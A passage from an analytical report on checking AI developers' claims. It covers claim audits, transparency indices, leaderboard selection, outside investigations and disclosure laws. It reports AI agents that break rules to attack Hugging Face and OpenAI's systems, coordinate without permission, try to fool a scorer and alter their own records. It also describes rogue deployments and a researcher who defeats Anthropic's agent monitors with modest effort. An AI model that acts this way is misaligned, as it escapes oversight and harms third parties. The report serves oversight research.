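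The table of results also gives a miss rate of 6.6% for the classifier's first stage on the same 52 actions, but no whole number of misses produces that rate. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, though it doesn't mention this in the post. An outsider could spot the discrepancy only because Anthropic published the number of actions.

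## Studies that graded the reports themselves

Several research teams have graded many company reports by a fixed rule and counted the results. These counts can show how often a report gives readers something to check. They are weak evidence of how often the reports are right, because most of the graders read the documents without testing the systems.

### Two audits of individual claims

*From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 24 HELM reports and 68 Hugging Face model cards, the descriptions developers post with their models. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD principles, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

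About a quarter of the 92 documents were HELM reports, which aren't first-party because HELM is a Stanford project that runs the same benchmarks on many developers' models. If those reports scored above average, the model cards averaged less than 38.1%. Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can write a card for it, so the result is also a poor guide to the long system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic.

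Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. That is almost exactly the interval for 412 independent claims, but the sample has four or five claims per document, and a writer who supports one claim well probably supports the others well too. With a correlation of 0.3 between claims in the same document, the interval would widen to roughly 31% to 45%.

A grade for how well a document supports a claim also doesn't show whether the claim is true. If Larch's false promise about version 3.2 came with a table of clean runs, a grader could call it well supported, while calling Larch's true claim about March unsubstantiated. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* separates three questions that a single grade can blur: what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the test is evidence for the claim.

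In *From Claim to Check*, also at ICML, Chaudhury applied a stricter rule to documents closer to this report's subject. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and checked whether a reader could validate each one using only what the developer had released with it. 21% passed. Claims usually failed because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or readers had no access to the material the test relied on. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

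### Missing settings in 101,843 results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Evaluation Cards*, merging leaderboards, test logs and benchmark descriptions into a database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the figure in the abstract; the body of the paper gives 101,955). The project is separate from the EvalCards format, although Dhar worked on both. Software calculates four signals from the database entries.

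| Signal | Question for the reader | Calculation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Flags a missing temperature (a setting for randomness) or output limit, and for agents a missing harness, test plan or run limits | Ignores other settings, such as the hardware |
| Completeness | How much documentation is there? | Share of 28 fields filled in for each benchmark | A filled field may contain poor information |
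| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | Labels scores as first-party or third-party and copies risk labels from another tool | Relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Can readers compare two scores? | Flags scores more than 5% apart and lists differences in set-up | Ignores chance |

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one field needed for a rerun. On agent benchmarks, every entry lacked the test plan and the run limits. They also compared entries for 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported scores. The outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' entries had 0.0%.

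A blank field in a database is weaker evidence that a developer left something out than a gap in the developer's own report. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* tells officials that a blank means "not reported". But many entries came from conversion software and copied leaderboards, and Reuel and colleagues accept that a field can be empty because nobody captured the information. A figure of exactly 0.0% suggests that whoever entered the developers' scores may have skipped those fields altogether. Checking the 180 original documents would show whether that happened.

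The completeness result has a similar problem. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or 3 of 28 fields. Much of the documentation comes from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably had no description, and its low score may mean only that the project hadn't processed its documentation yet. One of the 28 fields, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, stays empty unless a developer volunteers the answer, and none had.

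The findings on who reports what are more reliable. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported scores, so readers cannot compare them with another party's results. Results reported only by the developer made up 15.1% of those on agent benchmarks and 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance because much of a system card covers the company's private safety tests, which have no public benchmark for outsiders to run.

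In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of these gaps must be due to chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two honestly reported runs will differ by more than five percentage points over 40% of the time. The count also includes gaps in both directions, so it doesn't show that developers score their own models too high.

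### Company scores

Wan, Klyman and colleagues graded companies instead of claims in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They contacted 23 developers and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses the energy it used for training, or the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its risk tests. They asked the companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for those that didn't. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists who took part.

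| Group | Submitted a report | Submitted no report | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | None | 78 |
| Middle | Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | None | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The score partly measures effort, since a company that fills in the form can disclose information it had not yet taken the time to publish. But Anthropic submitted nothing and still disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, along with information OpenAI did not disclose.

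The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the two averages can't be compared directly. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The addition of new companies can't explain those drops, but harder indicators might. Disclosures that a company stopped making are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but didn't in 2025.

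The index's findings on tests agree with those of the claim audits. Companies usually publish evaluations, but with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. They also disclosed especially little about how people use their models and what effects that use has.

Wan and colleagues disclose that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Most system cards disclose less about their outside testers.

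An index of disclosure can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that does a great deal in private. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on promises made from 2023 onward and found an average of 52%. On protecting their models from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero, though some of them may have excellent security that they choose not to describe.

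### What agent developers disclose

Those scores concern models and the companies that develop them, while *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers deployed products. The researchers chose 30 widely used general-purpose agents, recorded 45 fields for each from public sources as of 31 December 2025, and had a second person review every entry. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 on safety, evaluation and impact (56%).

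Developers fairly often disclose the outline of an agent's architecture. Staufer and colleagues established that nearly all the agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that 20 of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The harness is harder to examine because 23 of the products are fully closed and outsiders have to rely on the developer's description. Only nine document any isolation of the agent from other systems, and another nine document no guardrails.

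Reports of safety tests are rarer still. Developers of 25 agents published no internal safety results, and Staufer and colleagues could document third-party testing for only three. Four had a system card for the agent itself, not just the underlying model, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as two. HubSpot, which sells agents to businesses, reports that a security firm tried to break into its product, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

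Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, so, as with STREAM, a full record doesn't show that a product is safe. They gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but the developers of only four agents replied with substantive comments, so other entries may be missing documents that a developer could have pointed to.

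*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found the same imbalance a year earlier, with ample information on capabilities and little on safety. The second edition used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure improved.

### Sponsors and results in medicine

Missing information matters more because a company's interests can affect its results. The best evidence of this effect comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors.

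| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to support any conclusion.

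Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on the usual checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported outcomes selectively, except that sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). They concluded that the standard checks can't explain the bias in sponsored studies. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies.

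Medical Xpress (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study that a checklist can miss, including how it frames the question and words the conclusions. A company that compares its new drug with a weak rival can run the trial perfectly and still get a favorable result. Another, innocent explanation is that companies may pay mainly for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. The review can't rule this out because sponsors weren't randomly assigned to studies.

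*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in later data from 409 industry-funded trials. Of the trials funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that industry funded jointly with others.

The direction of this effect probably carries over to AI, but the numbers don't. AI developers also choose the question, the rival product and the wording, usually without the trial registration and regulatory review that constrain drug companies, which could make the bias larger. But anyone with access can rerun a public benchmark on a released model in an afternoon, which should discourage developers from exaggerating those scores. Rerunning a benchmark can't check claims about live traffic or past incidents.

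The finding about checklists applies best to reports on deployed systems. Checking a report against STREAM and the eight properties would reveal a missing denominator, but even a fully documented test can be one the developer expected to pass.

### Twenty-seven variants of one model

The closest thing to a direct test in AI is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants there and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

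Suppose Larch submits $N$ variants whose measured scores scatter around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the expected score of the best is

$$\mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Choosing the best always helps, and the amount depends on $\sigma$.

The two sides disagree mainly about that number. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 in another, which can't both be right for the same simulation. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that the simulation used an arbitrary variance and puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula, that implies a $\sigma$ of about 5. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical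 note supporting the reply, explains that the low estimate comes from simulating identical submissions, so it measures only luck and leaves out real differences between variants.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena correctly replied that the intervals for the identical pair overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. One pair also can't show how large the effect is on average. But a developer who sees both scores and can choose which to publish can still benefit from noise.

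LMArena also denied any favouritism. It said its policy had been public since March 2024, every developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and large laboratories submit more because they build more. It also saw helping developers find their best model as a good thing. Willison thought LMArena's first public reply missed the main point, that the other variants' scores stay unpublished.

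Under its September 2025 rules, LMArena still lets developers test several variants and sends them the results privately, but it now marks such a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes correct a score that was high by luck. A developer that tested 27 candidates and picked the one these particular voters like keeps that advantage, and readers still see one score without the other 26.

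Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena, in turn, was defending its own product. Peer reviewers at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025, but they couldn't see the private scores either. Singh and colleagues established that selection took place and that it can raise a score. Only Meta and LMArena can work out how much it raised Meta's.

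### The properties most often missing

Of the eight properties, these studies most often find the named method missing. Missing methods account for most of the gaps in Evaluation Cards, even after allowing for blanks that the database created, and for one of the main failures in Chaudhury's audit. The trace to records is the next most often missing, since few developers release the prompts, code or logs behind a score. For agents, the named object is also often a problem, because the published tests usually cover the model and not the product.

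This ranking is incomplete because the headline results don't give separate rates for missing denominators, selection rules, intervals or editing rights. The leaderboard dispute suggests why missing selection rules are especially hard to count. A grader can see that a report omits a setting, but can't tell from the report that 26 other scores exist.

None of the studies shows that better-documented claims prove true more often. Testing this would require researchers to grade a set of claims on their documentation, test each claim independently and compare the error rates. The worst-documented claims would drop out because nobody could test them. The 180 pairs in Evaluation Cards with scores from both the developer and a third party come closest to the data needed. But the developers' entries recorded no settings, so researchers can't use them to check whether the two scores agree more closely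 when settings are documented.

The evidence from medicine is weak and not encouraging. In the data from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% of those without. Only 50 trials lacked a public protocol, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and a result that favours the sponsor may also be correct.

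## Outside checks and legal duties to report

A reader who grades a system card can see what the developer left out but can't tell whether the rest is true. To check that, outsiders have to test the system or examine the company's records, and what they can check depends mostly on their access. Anyone with an account can rerun a public test on a released model. Only people with the company's permission can read its logs, and so far companies have mostly set the terms of that access. Several governments now require some reporting by law.

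### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, runs the test itself on games it keeps from the public. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports scores for Astra of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

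The harness probably explains the whole gap between Astra's two headline scores, even though those runs also used different reasoning settings. In another run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. The higher-scoring headline run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

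Both scores are accurate. A customer whose software uses OpenAI's features for retaining reasoning will probably get results closer to the higher score. Someone comparing Astra with another company's model needs the Standard score, because that harness runs every developer's model the same way.

A widely shared comparison used scores from different harnesses, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes Astra look almost 13 times as good, but on the Standard harness, where Sol got its 7.8%, Astra did about eight times as well as Sol. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harness. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives the 99.9% without naming the harness.

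OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the official test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), it reported that scores tripled when it let its models retain their reasoning and condense conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings. If Sol's 7.8% tripled too, it would reach about 23%, and Astra's lead in the Provider Adapter would shrink to a factor of about four.

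ARC Prize needed only a working model and roughly $45,000 for the two runs. But a rerun can't show what an agent did last July, so outsiders need the company's records to check that.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three researchers study records of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

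OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read were from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. It excluded the agents' earlier misconduct in training, their further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its planned remedies.

METR had published its own requirements for such an investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached this agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them.

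| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, over three visits |
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No use of the internal prototype behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning |
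| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts, and valued that use at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, except the scope and general terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and in response METR corrected errors and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

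METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. In a footnote, METR adds that its researchers knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Anyone who depends on a company for future access is under the same pressure, whether or not they admit it. This pressure is more likely to soften a report's wording than to change its numbers, so readers should give the numbers more weight.

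### Tracing a hundred messages

A company can mislead investigators with genuine records by choosing which ones they see. METR found a good way to measure how much was missing.

METR had a copy of a shared board where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. It drew messages at random and searched its transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the set of transcripts was complete, METR should find the author of every message it drew.

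By the second visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. The random sample included 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and used that result to estimate that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

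METR then drew another random sample of 100 messages, all sent between 7 and 13 July, and searched the larger set for their authors:

- For 93, it found the exact action that had written the message.
- For six, it found the agent but not the action, in some cases because the transcript broke off too early.
- For one, it found no author.

(The rows of METR's own table add up to 101, because they list seven messages with a known agent and no known action.)

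METR concludes that it had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board. The sample supports this loosely, since 93 out of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%. METR also believes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity, which is a little too strong. Suppose that agents missing from the set had written 5% of the messages. The chance that a sample of 100 would contain no more than one of theirs is

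$$0.95^{100}+100\times0.05\times0.95^{99}\approx3.7\%$$

If they had written 3%, the chance would be about 19%. So the sample is decent evidence for "over 95%", but not for "well over 95%".

METR selected both the messages and most of the transcripts by their connection with one board, so an agent that joined the attack without using the board could be missing from both. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the agents' forbidden communication through the same software took place there, but METR didn't investigate that estimate carefully. Agents had also altered some of their own records, apparently in small tests.

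Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too much for three people to read in six days. Copies of Sol did most of the reading, including the search for authors, even though about 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on Sol. METR reports that these AI analysts made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR also couldn't rule out that the AI analysts had lied. Wijk calls their analysis "very credulous" in a *New York Times* article republished by The Indian Express.

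Despite these problems, the sampling produced a result that embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the result, and the researchers got about a thousand more transcripts. Cotra said the team learned only on its last day how the agents had organised themselves.

### What the agents wanted

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, partly because of labels that Sol gave to 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Sol labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

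These labels don't contradict OpenAI as much as METR's summary suggests, since nearly nine in ten agents also had the motive OpenAI gave. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that it had no time to inspect the labels carefully. A better argument for its view is that many of the agents were already confident their task had no solution, and so nothing to steal. The difference matters for prevention because locking up the solutions more securely wouldn't stop an agent that wants to fool the scorer, but removing the impossible tasks might.

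METR also gives some details of the prompt, which OpenAI hadn't published. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only one specified flaw in its target and would fail if it did anything else, so the agents broke an explicit rule.

### The case against OpenAI's terms

In the article republished by The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, says that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

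Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that confidentiality doesn't justify limited access, since outsiders inspect nuclear and aviation systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objects that "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company". It also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who complained of flawed tools making up for "completely inadequate human time".

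OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers, supported publication and would use the experience to improve future investigations. METR described OpenAI more favorably than the critics did. OpenAI was still investigating when the researchers arrived, and its staff answered their questions, supplied further data on request and raised the limit on their use of Sol tenfold. If METR had insisted on all its requirements, there might have been no outside investigation.

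METR's report is better evidence of how the agents behaved that week than either company's account, because METR read the agents' reasoning and measured how much of it was missing. But the critics are right about the report's scope. It doesn't show whether OpenAI has since repaired its controls, though a reader who remembers only that independent researchers investigated could easily assume it does.

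### Four companies at once

METR had negotiated broader access earlier in the year for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, such as how their staff used those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

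According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running despite a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's agents worked together for days without permission, which is close to what METR had described.

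As part of this work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would have great difficulty defeating the monitors, because they do most of their hard thinking in written reasoning that monitors can read. A company testing its own monitors could have run the same experiment, but would have had less reason to publish the finding that they could be defeated with modest effort.

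The Frontier Risk Report also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. METR collected them from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. The count depends partly on what each company chose to tell METR, so it can't be used as an incident rate or to rank the companies.

METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That claim comes from METR's progress report to its supporters, so it deserves the same caution as a company's praise for its own product.

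### Levels of assurance

The phrase "independently audited" can describe anything from two weeks of testing a chatbot to years of access to a company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how extensive an audit was. The levels apply to audits of a company's practices as well as its models.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
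|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of the model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, and staff interviews | Negligence, and favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
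| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

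Suppose Larch hires an AAL-1 auditor for its coding assistant. In three weeks, the auditor could well find that version 3.2 deletes whole folders without asking. But if Larch said it had run only one test of its filter, the auditor would have to take the company's word for it. At AAL-2, an auditor who sampled the test logs could find eleven other tests with worse results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, but they guess that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

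METR's investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly on this scale. It lasted six days, which is shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but the researchers read internal transcripts and questioned staff, which is more like AAL-2. At AAL-3, auditors could have examined the weeks before and after the attack without OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI couldn't have paid for the analysis.

The proposal also requires audit findings to state what would make them expire. If Larch replaces its filter in June, an audit from May no longer applies, and Larch should stop advertising it. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff have also contributed to AEF-1, a separate standard on the independence, access and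 transparency of outside evaluations.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. The levels are just as useful for describing an audit, but this incentive is a reason to examine the argument that everyone needs one.

### Accenture inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company while it trains a model and decides whether to release it, whereas most auditors arrive after the company has made its decisions. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would have access comparable to an employee's. They would test models and safeguards, follow decisions, talk to staff and check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Each company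 expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

An embedded evaluator could catch things that no later audit would find. An evaluator who is present when staff discuss a monitoring alert learns what the staff knew at the time, without the hindsight that affects every postmortem. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Even full access would be of little use to the public if the evaluator couldn't publish any findings.

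Anthropic is also paying for its own independent evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the company says in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic justified the arrangement by the work's importance and urgency.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint group to help large businesses adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on it. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, its consultants would have to explain it to their own clients.

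On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independent evaluation should require. As The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports, they said evaluators shouldn't belong to frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition.

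Financial auditing offers a precedent. After Enron collapsed, the United States barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies whose accounts they audit. Legislators didn't have to show that every such auditor was dishonest, because investors couldn't tell which ones were.

Anthropic's argument for Accenture is that the consultancy understands how businesses use AI. A large firm can also supply far more people than a small non-profit. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators within weeks.

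METR was one candidate, and was discussing a role it would fund itself. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. *Featured Research*, on METR's website, adds that companies have given it access and tokens. Using several evaluators with different sponsors would help more than searching for one with no ties, provided each can publish without the others' consent.

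### What the law requires

All of these checks depended on a company's consent, as did much of what the public learned about the Hugging Face incident. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed the forbidden internet access in May, and the company described it in August. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told the *New York Times*, in the article republished by The Indian Express, that he believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't know, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

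A few US states have begun to legislate. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* credits three state legislators with the country's first AI safety laws: Scott Wiener in California, Alex Bores in New York and a legislator named Didech in Illinois.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe and justify the removals as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator with legal powers can then compare the full version with the published one.

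SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

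The attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents were taking a test, though it was designed to measure hacking skill, not to make them deceive OpenAI. Whether trying to fool an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer is also debatable. Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may not hear about it, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state publishes only anonymised summaries.

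The third part of SB 53 applies most directly to first-party reports. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

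A ban on false statements could make reports vaguer. If the ban covered Larch and it wrote that its safeguard had stopped 990 of 1,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, a prosecutor could check the number. Writing "Our safeguards are highly effective" would carry much less risk. The ban therefore works best alongside rules on what a report must contain, but SB 53 specifies only topics, not denominators, selection rules or intervals.

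New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. California usually allows 15 days. Faster reports are likely to contain more mistakes, as Hugging Face's early guesses about its intruder show, so regulators should expect dated corrections and not punish honest ones.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which KTVU describes as the first American law to require outside safety auditors. The audits are due to start in 2028. How much they achieve will depend on who qualifies as an auditor and how much access the auditor gets, since an AAL-1 audit could count as an audit and still miss deliberate concealment.

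According to The Next Web, California's legislature passed SB 813 in August 2026, a bill under which the state would certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Certification could prevent companies from hiring unqualified auditors, but it doesn't determine who pays for the computing used in audits. OpenAI's $400,000 in credits covered six days of work on one incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must also test it against attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

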